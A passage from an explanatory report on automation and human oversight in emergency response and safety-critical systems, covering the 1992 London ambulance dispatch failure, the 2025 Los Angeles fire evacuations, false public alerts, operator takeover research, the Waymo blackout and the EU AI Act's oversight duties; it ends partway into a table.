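Each problem made the others worse. The software produced a message for staff whenever something did not fit, and soon there were so many messages that some scrolled off the screen unread. The growing lists slowed the computer. Patients who were still waiting rang again, which lengthened the telephone queue, and the software did not recognise all the repeat calls. Frustrated crews reported their status less reliably, so the software had the correct position of fewer and fewer ambulances.

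Staff were supposed to sort out the exceptions, but the service had also made that harder by rearranging the control room the same day. They sat in unfamiliar places, without paper records and away from the colleagues they used to solve problems with. A person can correct one wrong position with a radio call, but these staff faced hundreds of errors at once, and their only picture of the fleet came from the system that contained them.

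The inquiry found that the computer had mostly done what its designers intended on those two days and had not failed in a technical sense. The software did not use AI in today's sense, but a better method of choosing ambulances would still have relied on the same wrong positions. A service that wants to automate the choice today would have to test the system with missing and false data, and with enough simultaneous errors to overload the staff.

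On the afternoon of 27 October, the service went back to letting people choose which ambulances to send, while the computer still recorded and printed the calls. That worked reasonably well until the early hours of 4 November, when the system froze because a programming error had gradually used up the server's memory. The backup server did not take over, so the staff returned to pen and paper.

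## Why do people still coordinate the response to an emergency?

Sending an ambulance is usually one decision about one patient. Responding to a large fire takes hundreds of decisions that depend on each other, and several agencies share them. For example, police can't evacuate a neighbourhood until someone tells them where the fire is heading, and the residents' cars may then block the fire engines coming in. People still do nearly all of this coordination, while software mostly supplies maps and carries messages.

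### The Incident Command System

California's fire agencies developed the Incident Command System in the 1970s, after fires in which crews from different agencies had used different terms, radio channels and chains of command. It is now the US standard for all kinds of emergencies. An incident commander sets the objectives, and four sections carry them out: operations directs the crews, planning tracks events and writes the next plan, logistics finds supplies, and finance records the costs. Each responder takes orders from only one leader.

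When several agencies share responsibility, their leaders form a unified command. They agree on one set of objectives and one operations chief, but each agency keeps its own legal authority.

A leader normally directs about five people or teams, because it is hard to keep track of many more under pressure. With five under each leader, a commander can direct 625 firefighters through three layers of leaders. A firefighter's report may have to pass up through the same layers, and each can delay or change it. If software helped every leader direct ten, two layers would be enough. But leaders also look after their crews' safety, so faster messages alone would not justify putting ten under each leader.

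Everyone involved needs the same information about where the fire is, where the crews are and which areas have orders to leave. Commanders who run short of engines ask neighbouring agencies for them under mutual aid agreements, and pass any unfilled requests to the region and the state. If several fires are burning at once, someone has to decide which gets the next engine.

### One night in Altadena

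The Eaton Fire started on the evening of 7 January 2025 in the mountains above Altadena, a community in Los Angeles County. Crews were already fighting the Palisades Fire about 30 miles away. Together the two fires killed 31 people and destroyed more than 16,000 structures.

A unified command that included the county fire department chose which zones to evacuate. A representative of the county's emergency management office then relayed the choice to an operations centre, where staff sent alerts to residents' phones. The table follows these decisions through the night. It draws on a synopsis from Los Angeles County and on the county's *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026), by the consultancy Citygate. Lake Avenue is a long street that runs north to south through Altadena.

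| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:45 p.m. | Wind grounds all aircraft, so commanders can no longer see the fire from above. |
| 6:48 p.m. | An alert tells people in 12 zones to watch for further news. |
| 7:26 p.m. | The first evacuation orders go out, for areas east of Lake Avenue. |
| By 10:30 p.m. | Orders and warnings cover 27 more zones. |
| 10:50 p.m. | Callers start to report fire west of Lake Avenue, but later damage inspections list none of the places they named. |
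| 12:55 a.m. | The first confirmed building fire west of Lake Avenue. |
| 2:18 a.m. | Fire staff report by radio that the fire seems to be moving west along the foothills. |
| About 3:00 a.m. | The representative relays new zones to the operations centre. |
| 3:25 a.m. | The first evacuation orders west of Lake Avenue go out. |
| About 5:13 a.m. | The main fire front crosses Lake Avenue. |

Two and a half hours passed between the first confirmed building fire west of Lake Avenue and the first orders there. For the first 83 minutes, the command apparently did not know that the fire was spreading west. It then took about 42 minutes to choose the zones and pass them on, and the operations centre took another 25 to send the alerts. Better information might have shortened the first period, and planning software might have shortened the second. The third mostly involved relaying a decision, which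 a computer can do in seconds.

#### Were the orders late?

Citygate concluded that commanders did not delay the orders. They acted once they learned the fire was moving west, and the orders went out almost two hours before the main front crossed Lake Avenue. That comparison favors the commanders, because wind-blown embers had been starting fires ahead of the front. The county fire department also initiated the investigation of its own decisions, although Citygate checked people's memories against other records.

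The state auditor found that nine groups of zones in the Eaton Fire received alerts only when the fire was within half a mile or had already arrived, according to MyNewsLA's *Audit Finds Delayed Alerts in Palisades, Eaton Fires* (2026). All 19 people killed by that fire died in those zones. The auditor did not establish that late or missing alerts contributed to any deaths, and the fire's speed could explain both the late alerts and the deaths.

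The two findings are compatible, because commanders may have acted reasonably on what they knew while the organisation as a whole took too long to find out where the fire was and tell residents. A machine in the commander's place would have lacked the same information.

### Which reasons would survive better tools?

#### Voice and missing information

Much of the information in an emergency arrives by radio or telephone, often in fragments and over noise. Speech recognition still makes many mistakes on emergency calls, but it is improving, and software can follow a hundred radio channels at once. The need for people to handle voice traffic therefore comes from the limits of present tools.

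Better transcription would not supply facts that nobody has reported. In Altadena the aircraft were on the ground, it was dark, and smoke hid much of the fire. Crews could still drive towards the flames and look, which is how the command learned at 2:18 a.m. that the fire was moving west. This is a reason to have people at the scene, but it doesn't show that a person has to combine their reports.

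#### Improvised plans

No written plan fits every disaster, so commanders have to improvise, and they do not always do it well. Citygate found that commanders at the Eaton fire used tactics that had worked for decades and had no process for stepping outside that strategy to plan for a fire spreading from house to house. It recommends assigning every very dangerous fire a specialist whose only job is to advise commanders on whether their strategy is still working.

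AI could do part of that specialist's job. It can generate alternative plans quickly and keep comparing the current plan with new reports while the commanders deal with the next rescue. Its training data may not include a fire like this one, but most of the commanders had never seen one either. The need to improvise is no longer a strong reason to exclude machines from planning.

#### Competing goals

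Agencies in a unified command want different things. During the Eaton Fire, commanders and some nearby cities discussed at length how many people to move and when. Another concern was the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a space research centre whose lithium-ion batteries could give off toxic fumes if they burned. An engine sent to protect the laboratory could not also protect a street of houses.

Software can show each side the likely consequences of a choice, for instance by estimating how long it would take to evacuate a city, and it can propose compromises. But a mayor who accepts a risk for residents still has to answer to them, so this reason for having people coordinate would remain even with better tools. Agencies could still settle more of these disputes before a fire starts.

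#### Legal authority

Someone with legal authority has to order an evacuation, which is a reason for a person to approve the order. This requirement doesn't determine whether people or AI do the analysis and send the alerts. Better technology wouldn't remove the requirement, but a legislature could by authorising automatic orders.

Human authority can be unclear too. In its summary of an outside review, Los Angeles County (2025) admits that its policies on evacuation warnings and orders were outdated and contradictory, and did not specify who was responsible for issuing them. Even if software had drafted a perfect order, it would still have been unclear who should approve it.

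#### Common ground

*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) argues that people can work together only if they can predict each other. They can do so because they have common ground, meaning shared knowledge and assumptions, and each can correct any differences that arise. For example, a crew leader who hears "we're pulling back" knows which road the others will take, and asks them when in doubt.

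Common ground between field staff and commanders may have broken down in Altadena shortly before midnight. Fire staff in the field recalled suggesting that commanders evacuate the foothills as far west as La Cañada, which would have included western Altadena, but staff in the unified command did not remember this. Text messages that surfaced later named only two zones, both in Sierra Madre to the east, and asked to evacuate them "all along the foothill". McChrystal Group's *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026), an amendment to the outside review, concludes that the messages do not confirm the wider suggestion. They don't rule it out either, because a phone call preceded them and the amendment cites no recording of the call.

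Both zones in the messages already had evacuation orders. Either the sender did not know this or meant something more than the messages stated. An AI assistant with access to the alert system could have pointed out the existing orders and asked whether the sender meant other zones. It could also have recorded the answer, so that investigators did not have to rely on memory.

A machine needs more than a good map to be useful on such a team. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a “Team Player” in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein and Woods, 2004) describes what it would have to do. Besides being predictable and easy to redirect, as in coactive design, it has to read people's signals, negotiate over goals, direct attention to what matters and keep the effort of coordinating low. One of the paper's examples is a driver who turns on the hazard lights to warn others that the car may not behave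 as they expect. A planning system should give a similar signal when it loses its satellite data.

Language models can now do several of these things, which machines could not do in 2004. They can request clarification of an ambiguous message, explain a plan in ordinary words and change it on request. Keeping the effort low is harder, because each clarifying question takes up a radio channel and a tired person's attention. An assistant that queried every vague message would soon be a nuisance. It also needs a record of what people say. If two commanders change the plan while standing beside a truck, the assistant will be working from the old plan unless somebody updates it.

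The difficulty of establishing common ground with a machine is partly a limit of present tools. Even with better tools, common ground would still depend on an agreement that each team member will warn the others before abandoning the plan. People who have trained together have reason to trust one another to keep that agreement. To trust a machine similarly, they would need a record of its performance in exercises and real incidents, and a software update could make that record a poor guide to its later behavior.

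### The case against leaving it to people

McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025), the outside review that the county commissioned, found a series of weaknesses in the response to the two fires rather than a single point of failure. These included unclear authority, too few staff and technology that kept each department's information separate. The emergency management office had 37 full-time employees, and the sheriff's department had more than 900 vacancies.

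Information often failed to reach the people who needed it. The review found that commanders often could not see in real time what their field units saw, according to LAist. The Palisades Fire had similar problems. The state audit found that the water department had not told the Los Angeles Fire Department when it drained a reservoir, and the fire department had not told the water department about more than 1,200 hydrants that needed repair, nine of them in the Palisades area. Connected databases could have shared both facts automatically.

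People also did not always follow rules they had written in calmer conditions. MyNewsLA reports that the fire department left 28 available engines unstaffed before the Palisades Fire, despite a warning of especially dangerous weather. Auditors found that the department based this decision on perceived financial constraints instead of its own staffing criteria. If a program had applied the criteria, someone would at least have had to override them openly.

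Warnings from lower ranks can also go unheeded in a hierarchy. The Palisades Fire grew from an earlier fire that had kept burning underground. MyNewsLA's *State Investigation Affirms Failures of LA City, County Response* (2026) describes reports that a captain had seen smoke at the site and that firefighters had objected to removing a hose, but a battalion chief ordered them to remove it. The investigators found no evidence that the department went back to look for hot spots before the dangerous winds arrived. They recommended that the department encourage firefighters to raise such concerns and that commanders resolve them before moving crews elsewhere.

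Having a formal command system did not guarantee clear command during the Palisades Fire. The Los Angeles police had several incident-management teams in charge of their operation, according to ABC7's *LAPD's response during Palisades Fire was marked by miscommunication, confusion, report says*. They also had trouble with zone maps when the evacuation area spread into other parts of the city.

Human coordinators also have other duties. In Altadena, the need was so great that some senior fire and sheriff's staff evacuated residents themselves. This probably saved lives, but according to the county's own synopsis, it made it harder for them to keep overseeing the operation. Software could have kept tracking the fire while they helped residents leave.

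Reviews after disasters often fail to correct such problems. *Los Angeles County after-action report identifies missteps in Palisades Fire* (Abel, 2026) reports that the county had not carried out some recommendations made after the 2018 Woolsey Fire.

This is a strong case against how people coordinated the response to these fires, but a weaker one for handing the work to AI, because no one has tested how an AI would have handled the same night. Many of the remedies are ordinary, such as clear policies, enough staff and compatible software, so a better-run human command might have avoided much of the delay.

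A separate investigation for California's governor drew on interviews with nearly 300 people from 22 agencies, but some agencies gave incomplete information and some operational records were sparse, according to CalMatters' *No single failure caused LA fires, report finds. Who fixes the system?* (2026). Thomas Cova, who studies evacuations, accepted that conditions had been dire, but thought the county's outside review had not explained what delayed the alerts to western Altadena, FireRescue1 reports. Without knowing why people were slow, it is hard to say whether AI would have been faster.

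### AI tools in the command post

Most tools that fire services have adopted so far give responders a shared picture of the emergency and leave the planning to people. *A software platform streamlines emergency response* (Gaines, 2025) describes a web-based system from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory that lets responders from different agencies work on the same map. Californian crews used it during a 2010 wildfire to share the fire's size, its rate of spread and their units' positions. The system is free and has users in several countries, so missing technology does not explain why Los Angeles County lacked a common map in 2025.

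The county has since changed its tools. *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases Independent Investigation Findings* (2026) lists additions to Tablet Command, the department's incident management software, and the use of FireGuard, a National Guard programme that maps fires from satellite data. The department is also testing OroraTech satellite images to track fires and flying embers when aircraft can't take off, but the announcement gives no results.

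Satellite maps would probably have helped at only some points in the Eaton Fire. The FireGuard maps that Citygate examined afterwards do not show the fire directly affecting the western neighbourhoods at about 11:30 p.m., so they would not have supported evacuating them then. The maps could have been more useful after midnight, when spot fires were starting ahead of the main front, if they had arrived quickly enough and in enough detail.

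There is even less evidence about AI that recommends plans. *AI is an assistant, not an automator* (FireRescue1, August 2026) reports that a speaker urged fire chiefs to use AI for routine work and leave judgement and accountability to people. Trials would be needed to show whether dividing the work this way leads to better decisions.

Researchers could test a planning system inexpensively by replaying a past fire. They would give it the radio traffic, emergency calls and satellite maps in the order they arrived, and record when it first recommended evacuating each zone. They would also have to count the zones it recommended evacuating that never burned, because a system could avoid late warnings by recommending that the whole county evacuate at once. The Eaton Fire would be a poor choice for testing a language model whose training data may include the investigations. An unpublished exercise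 would be a fairer test, especially if some of the crews' positions were wrong, as the ambulance positions were in London in 1992.

### Two kinds of public alert

Some alerts already go out without human approval. Earthquake early warning is an extreme case of the time-available test from nuclear engineering. Sensors near the source detect the first, weaker waves before the damaging ones have spread far. The damaging waves travel at roughly 3.5 kilometres a second, so they take 20 seconds to reach a town 70 kilometres away. If the system needs 8 seconds to detect the earthquake and send an alert, people in the town have 12 seconds to take cover. If an official also took 15 seconds to check the data, the warning would arrive after the damaging waves.

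Automatic alerts are sometimes wrong. On 5 January 2018, Japan's system mistook two small earthquakes in different regions for one larger one and warned people around Tokyo of strong shaking. In December 2025, the US system, ShakeAlert, warned people in Nevada and California of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake that had not happened. In 2023, Google's phone-based system badly underestimated the first of two large earthquakes in Turkey, and very few people received its most urgent warning.

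Eight days after the Japanese false alarm, a person caused a worse one in Hawaii. On 13 January 2018, the state's emergency management agency warned residents of an incoming ballistic missile. The US Federal Communications Commission found that a supervisor had started an unannounced drill at a change of shift. The recorded message included the word "exercise" but also "This is not a drill". One officer said he had believed the attack was real. He chose the live alert instead of the test and confirmed it when the software prompted him.

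The confirmation question did not help because the officer was sure it was not a drill. Others in the room had understood that it was a drill and could have corrected him, but the system let one person send the alert. The agency then took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones, partly because it had no message ready for a false alarm. It later required two people to send an alert.

A missile from North Korea would take about 20 minutes to reach Hawaii, so there was time for a second person to check the message, though not for a long discussion. After a false earthquake warning, people spend a short time under a table, but after the false missile alert, many people in Hawaii spent more than half an hour expecting to die. Automatic alerts are easiest to justify when a check would use up most of the warning time and a false alarm does little harm.

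### A rule for evacuation warnings

An evacuation order allows more time than either of these alerts, but a mistaken one can do more lasting harm because it puts frail people on the road and fills streets that others may need. An evacuation warning only tells people to get ready and leaves them free to stay, so the two messages could have different levels of automation.

Commanders in the Eaton Fire sometimes issued warnings to the zones next to those with evacuation orders, but Citygate notes that this was not yet policy. Suppose software had issued these warnings every time unless a commander objected within five minutes, which is level 6 on the ten-level scale. The first orders, at 7:26 p.m., extended to Lake Avenue, so the zones just across the street would have received a warning by about 7:31, almost eight hours before their evacuation orders. The software would not have needed to predict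 the fire's path or understand radio messages.

The rule would also have warned people around every other edge of the evacuation area, many of whom were never in danger. People who get repeated false warnings can learn to ignore the next one. The agencies could agree beforehand on how many needless warnings they will accept. They would still need people to go door to door, because power cuts and damaged lines may have kept alerts from reaching some phones, and some older residents were not following the alerts.

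## Can operators be kept ready to take over?

An operator who has five minutes to veto a machine's action must be able to judge the situation in that time. People who only watch a process tend to lose track of it, and they lose skills they no longer use. Designers have tried to prevent this by giving operators some of the work back, showing them more of what the machine is doing, warning them earlier and making them practise. Robotaxi companies have instead changed the job so that a remote worker answers queries from the car and does not have to drive it.

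### Giving work back

Adaptive automation changes how much of the work the machine does during operation. It can return a task to the operator for a while so they have to engage with it again. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this in three 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation similar to the one in the 1993 complacency experiment. An automated routine monitored the engines, and participants had to notice when it failed.

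In one group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did so. Control groups left the task automated throughout. For the first 40 minutes, all the groups were poor at noticing failures. After the ten minutes of manual control, the first two groups noticed significantly more of them.

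The experiment ended about 40 minutes later, so it can't show how often an operator would need another period of manual control. Giving the task back only to people who monitor badly requires fewer handovers, but the computer can measure each person's monitoring only if the automation fails often enough. Real automation rarely does, so an employer would have to introduce faults deliberately.

*The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance* (Kaber and Endsley, 2004) varied how much the machine did and for how long. People worked manually except during periods of low, intermediate or high automation, which made up 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. They also monitored a separate display as a second task.

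The level of automation mainly affected situation awareness and performance on the main task. Low automation gave the best performance. Intermediate automation gave better awareness, but this did not improve performance or reduce workload. The length of the automated periods mainly affected perceived workload and performance on the second task, which improved as the periods got longer. Low automation did not give the best performance when it ran for 60% of the time, although each setting was the best on its own. Designers therefore have to test the level and the schedule together.

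#### Who should make the switch?

Changing the division of work during operation can also cause mode confusion. In *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (Montgomery, 2001), students kept two water reservoirs at safe levels while watching a set of gauges, and a computer could take over watching the gauges. The system performed best when the computer took over after the student's performance dropped and the student decided when to take the gauges back. But this gain depended on leaving the gauges automated for much of the time.

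When the computer made the switches, students more often pressed keys for a task that was no longer theirs. In a second experiment, the computer signalled when to switch and the student made the change. Students then made proportionally fewer of these errors than when the computer switched the automation on by itself.

A US Army study (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026, in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*) also supports letting the person make the switch. In it, 24 military pilots did four cockpit-like tasks at once, in four ten-minute blocks. Software estimated their workload from the tasks on the screen. When the estimate got too high, the software either took over a task or suggested that the pilot hand one over. Similarly, it either returned tasks itself or suggested that the pilot take them back.

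The researchers measured awareness with SAGAT, the stop-and-ask method, on a scale from 0 to 1. Comprehension scores were higher when pilots made the switch themselves: 0.85 against 0.70 with a simple display, and 0.82 against 0.57 with a more informative one. However, one comprehension question asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and a pilot who had pressed the switches would probably remember that. Scores for perceiving the system's current state fell, from 0.62 to 0.51 and from 0.66 to 0.60.

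Pilots who made the switches also spent less time looking at the automated tasks. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as greater trust, but it could equally be complacency, since the automation was designed to score only 80% to 85% on each task.

#### Can a system tell when someone is unready?

A system that adapts to the operator needs a sign that they are about to perform badly. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, looked for such a sign in 204 students doing simulated air traffic control. For half the students, the automation resolved conflicts between aircraft by itself, while for the others it only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. Both versions missed six of the 30 conflicts, which the student then had to resolve.

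Students with the more automated version took about 12 seconds longer to resolve missed conflicts, though they resolved a similar share of them. This partly supports the lumberjack effect.

Every three minutes, the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10. The odds that a student would resolve the next missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75 when their workload was one point above their own average, and by a factor of 1.40 when their fatigue was. A one-point rise in trust improved the odds by a factor of 1.36, which may mean that the student had learned when the automation was likely to fail. Engagement made no clear difference overall.

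These results are not yet consistent enough to use for controlling a machine. In an earlier study by the same group, students responded more slowly after their trust rose, and workload had no effect. Griffiths and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier findings on trust and fatigue.

Even with a reliable workload signal, the designer would face a dilemma. Overloaded operators are more likely to miss a failure, and giving them back a task could increase that risk, but taking a task away leaves them with more automation to supervise.

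Questions every three minutes would also be a nuisance at work. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a simulator that instead reduces automation when brain signals suggest that a controller's vigilance has dropped. The controller then has to accept aircraft and resolve conflicts by hand. The display also highlights any aircraft that has flown 1.5 nautical miles since the controller last looked at it. Such a system may detect drowsiness, but an alert operator can still misunderstand the situation. The physiological models that Smith and colleagues tested could not predict comprehension at all.

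### Showing what the automation is doing

A transparent system shows the operator what the automation is responsible for, what it is doing and what effect it is having. The best evidence comes from three experiments with licensed nuclear crews in full-plant simulators, which Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) report in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. The first two covered automation that acts on individual parts of the plant, such as controllers and interlocks (which block an action under certain conditions). Making this automation visible appeared to improve the crews' performance. The third covered software that carried out whole procedures and had its own displays, and the benefit did not appear.

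An interlock is fairly easy to explain. If a pump will not start because the level in a tank is too low, a message beside the pump can say so. Software that works through a procedure has a goal, a current step and reasons for choosing that step, and an operator may have to follow all of them to notice that it has chosen the wrong procedure. This extra work may be why the third experiment failed, but the separate displays could also have caused the failure. An AI agent is more like the procedure software than the interlock, so a designer should not assume that showing its reasoning will keep a supervisor ready to take over.

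The Army study's averages don't support its stronger conclusion that detailed displays increase workload and that pilots should normally have simple ones. Its detailed display added a panel with the pilot's estimated workload and the thresholds at which the software would suggest or make a switch. Pilots rated their workload at about 60 to 62 out of 100 in all four conditions. With the panel, they had higher multitasking efficiency (0.76 and 0.83, compared with 0.62 and 0.64 without it) and higher scores for noticing warning lights.

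According to the summary, pilots were also better at foreseeing events without the panel, but they averaged 0.21 and 0.36 on this measure without it and 0.72 and 0.54 with it. Only comprehension was clearly better with the simple display. Unless the table of averages is wrong, the study is weak evidence for hiding information from pilots.

### Warning people before the handover

An automated system that can predict when it will reach its limits can give people time to prepare. Research on automated cars shows that the time drivers take to grasp the wheel is a poor measure of how much warning they need. In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues put 20 drivers in a moving simulator and had them answer trivia questions on a tablet while the car drove itself. The car alerted them to take over 5, 10 or 30 seconds before an event such as a slow vehicle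 or a motorway exit. After taking over, they took another 15 to 25 seconds to start driving normally.

If a driver takes two seconds to respond and another 15 to 25 to return to normal driving, a system that relies on normal driving has to give 17 to 27 seconds' notice. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 400 to 700 metres in those 15 to 25 seconds. A ten-second warning may be enough to brake for an obstacle, but the driver will still be steering or watching the road less well than usual when the car reaches it.

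Schwarz and colleagues review other experiments on how drivers use extra time before taking over. In one, drivers had either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. They could take over within about two seconds either way, but with only five seconds they braked more and had less time to check their blind spots. In another, drivers took over about two seconds after an urgent alert, but took an average of 17 seconds when the alerts became gradually more urgent. The slower response was not necessarily worse, because a countdown showed those drivers how long they had.

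A system can't warn its operator of a failure it doesn't detect. In the 20-driver experiment, every request to take over arrived as intended, so the results don't show how drivers respond to silent failures. The Air France 447 crew had no notice before the autopilot disconnected.

The simulated car would also slow down and pull over if the driver did not respond. No driver in the experiment needed this fallback, but it means a distracted driver is not the last protection against a crash. An aircraft has no equivalent, because it can't stop in the air while the crew work out what is wrong.

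### Practising without the machine

Some evidence from doctors who use AI now supports Bainbridge's warning about fading skills. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied bowel examinations at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the video. They compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

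The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, was surprised by the result and suspected that the doctors had come to rely too heavily on AI, Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune.

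The study did not assign examinations at random, so something else may have changed at the same time. Sánchez suggests differences between the patients, seasonal variation and longer-term trends. Once the centres had AI, the patients whom doctors still examined without it may also have differed from earlier patients.

A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least five millimetres.

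| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did about as well after the AI period as before it, so they had apparently neither lost skill nor learned anything lasting from the AI. The experienced doctors' detection rate did not change significantly either. The confidence interval for their odds of detection ran from 24% lower to 12% higher, which is evidence against a fall as large as the Polish estimate but doesn't rule out a smaller one.

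The Norwegian result may not apply to doctors who depend on AI. The experienced doctors found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may have kept searching as they always had. The two studies also counted different growths, and neither assigned doctors at random. Together they make loss of skill a real possibility, but they do not establish how common or large it is.

The Polish result also gives reason to doubt that practice without AI preserves skill. In the three months after AI was introduced, the 19 doctors did an average of 34 examinations each without it. If their skill did decline, doing about eleven unassisted examinations a month did not prevent it. A trial could assign doctors different amounts of unassisted work and compare their detection rates.

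Airlines have a similar problem. In a 2013 safety alert, the FAA advised them to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand, for example when workload is low. It suggested doing so outside the airspace where aircraft cruise with reduced vertical spacing, which generally begins at 29,000 feet. This is sensible, but it leaves pilots little manual practice at the altitude where Air France 447 lost its autopilot. They have to practise high-altitude manual flying in a simulator, and the exercise has to include the surprise and confusing messages of a real failure.

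Practice on live work adds losses, and adds more as the machine improves. In the earlier call-sorting example, a person alone had an average loss of 60 units per call. When supervisors caught 60% of errors, the average was 38 with the weaker machine and 14 with the better one. If the service returned one call in ten to people for practice, the catch rate would have to rise to just over 63% with the weaker machine, or about 86% with the better one, to offset the added loss. Simulator sessions avoid the extra errors on real calls but still take up staff time.

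### Answering questions from a distance

Robotaxi companies avoid a sudden handover by leaving the car in control. A car that is unsure what to do generally stops and asks a remote worker, who can answer without having followed the journey. One worker can therefore support many cars, as long as they don't all need help at once.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

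More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car in person. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

Remote help can run out quickly when many cars need it at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask one question for every ten hours of driving, and an answer takes a minute. Two workers can handle that. If a blackout makes each car ask every ten minutes, keeping them all moving would take about 100 workers. With ten workers, each car would wait about an hour and a half for every ten minutes of driving. Waymo's real figures may be very different, and at a hearing in March 2026 the company declined to say how many remote workers it had for its fleet.

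Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble started. The outage also hit mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a remote worker can't help a car that has no connection. The same event can therefore leave more cars needing help and prevent remote workers from reaching them.

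Answering each car separately may not clear a jam either. Some robotaxis were blocking others, according to an analysis by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. In that case, someone with an overview of the street has to decide which car moves first.

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce its cars' dependence on people. It began giving the cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions with fewer requests for confirmation. It also told the hearing that it had increased training for its emergency hotline staff and created a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first.

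Waymo had already reduced its fleet when floods hit the Bay Area on 18 November 2026, and it paused the service at around 11 a.m. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026) lists two disabled or obstructing cars. That is far fewer than in the blackout, but a flood affects fewer junctions than a power cut, so the comparison can't show how much the new measures helped. Withdrawing cars early at least reduces the number that can need help at once.

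### What can a safety case count on?

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. If it relies on a person taking over, it needs evidence of how often and how quickly people succeed when they do not expect the failure. Few of these remedies have such evidence.

Designers should rely most on giving operators enough time to take over, with an automatic fallback if they don't. Designers can measure how long operators take to return to normal performance, set the warning early enough for the slower ones, and test what the machine does if nobody responds. This works only if the machine can detect the limit it is approaching and reach a safe state by itself. Stopping a car at the roadside is safe, for example, but it may not be if the car blocks a fire station.

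Showing operators what simple automation is doing is also well supported by evidence from licensed crews in realistic simulators. For software that runs whole procedures, the developer should have to show that its particular display helps.

Operators need manual practice wherever the safety case expects them to do the job by hand. But hours of practice are weak evidence that they are ready to take over, since nobody knows how many hours are enough. Regular, unannounced tests would provide better evidence. Returning tasks to people at intervals is worth trying for the same reason as practice, but the safety case should not assume any gain until the organisation running the system has measured one with its own staff. Systems that adjust automation in response to operators' fatigue, workload or brain signals are still too unreliable to count on.

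Remote assistance can be a sound backup for isolated problems. For a blackout or an earthquake, a robotaxi company has to show that it has enough staff and working communications, or that its vehicles can clear the road without either. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after a failed response to a blackout, regulators should require proof that the company can handle an earthquake. The company could provide some of that proof by running a drill on a closed site, cutting the data links to part of its fleet and counting how many cars still get out of the way.

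## What do regulators require a human to do?

A regulator has to decide whether to accept a safety case that relies on a person. Under the EU's AI Act, the duties depend mainly on what the software is for. Europe's aviation regulator classifies AI by the role it leaves to people, and US nuclear rules depend partly on whether a plant needs human action to stay safe.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the supplier must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the supplier must enable them to:

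- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

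These duties require much more than having somebody present, but neither article specifies how many errors an overseer must catch, how quickly, or how many cases one person may handle. The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can exempt police and border authorities.

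The AI Act is unusual among laws in naming automation bias. A law article, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argues that the Act's duty to enable awareness of this bias will be hard to enforce, and that its focus on suppliers neglects design and context as causes. For example, a supplier can put a warning in the manual, but an ambulance service decides how many calls each person handles. Awareness may also do little good, since a 20-hour AI course did not protect doctors from wrong suggestions.

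The stop button works better for some machines than others. If a dispatch centre stops its software during a storm, the calls keep coming, so the button helps only if staff can run the centre without the software.

#### Which emergency software is high-risk?

The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches responders or sets their priority, according to *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* by the European Emergency Number Association (EENA). The table gives some of the examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services*.

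| What the software does | Status |
|---|---|
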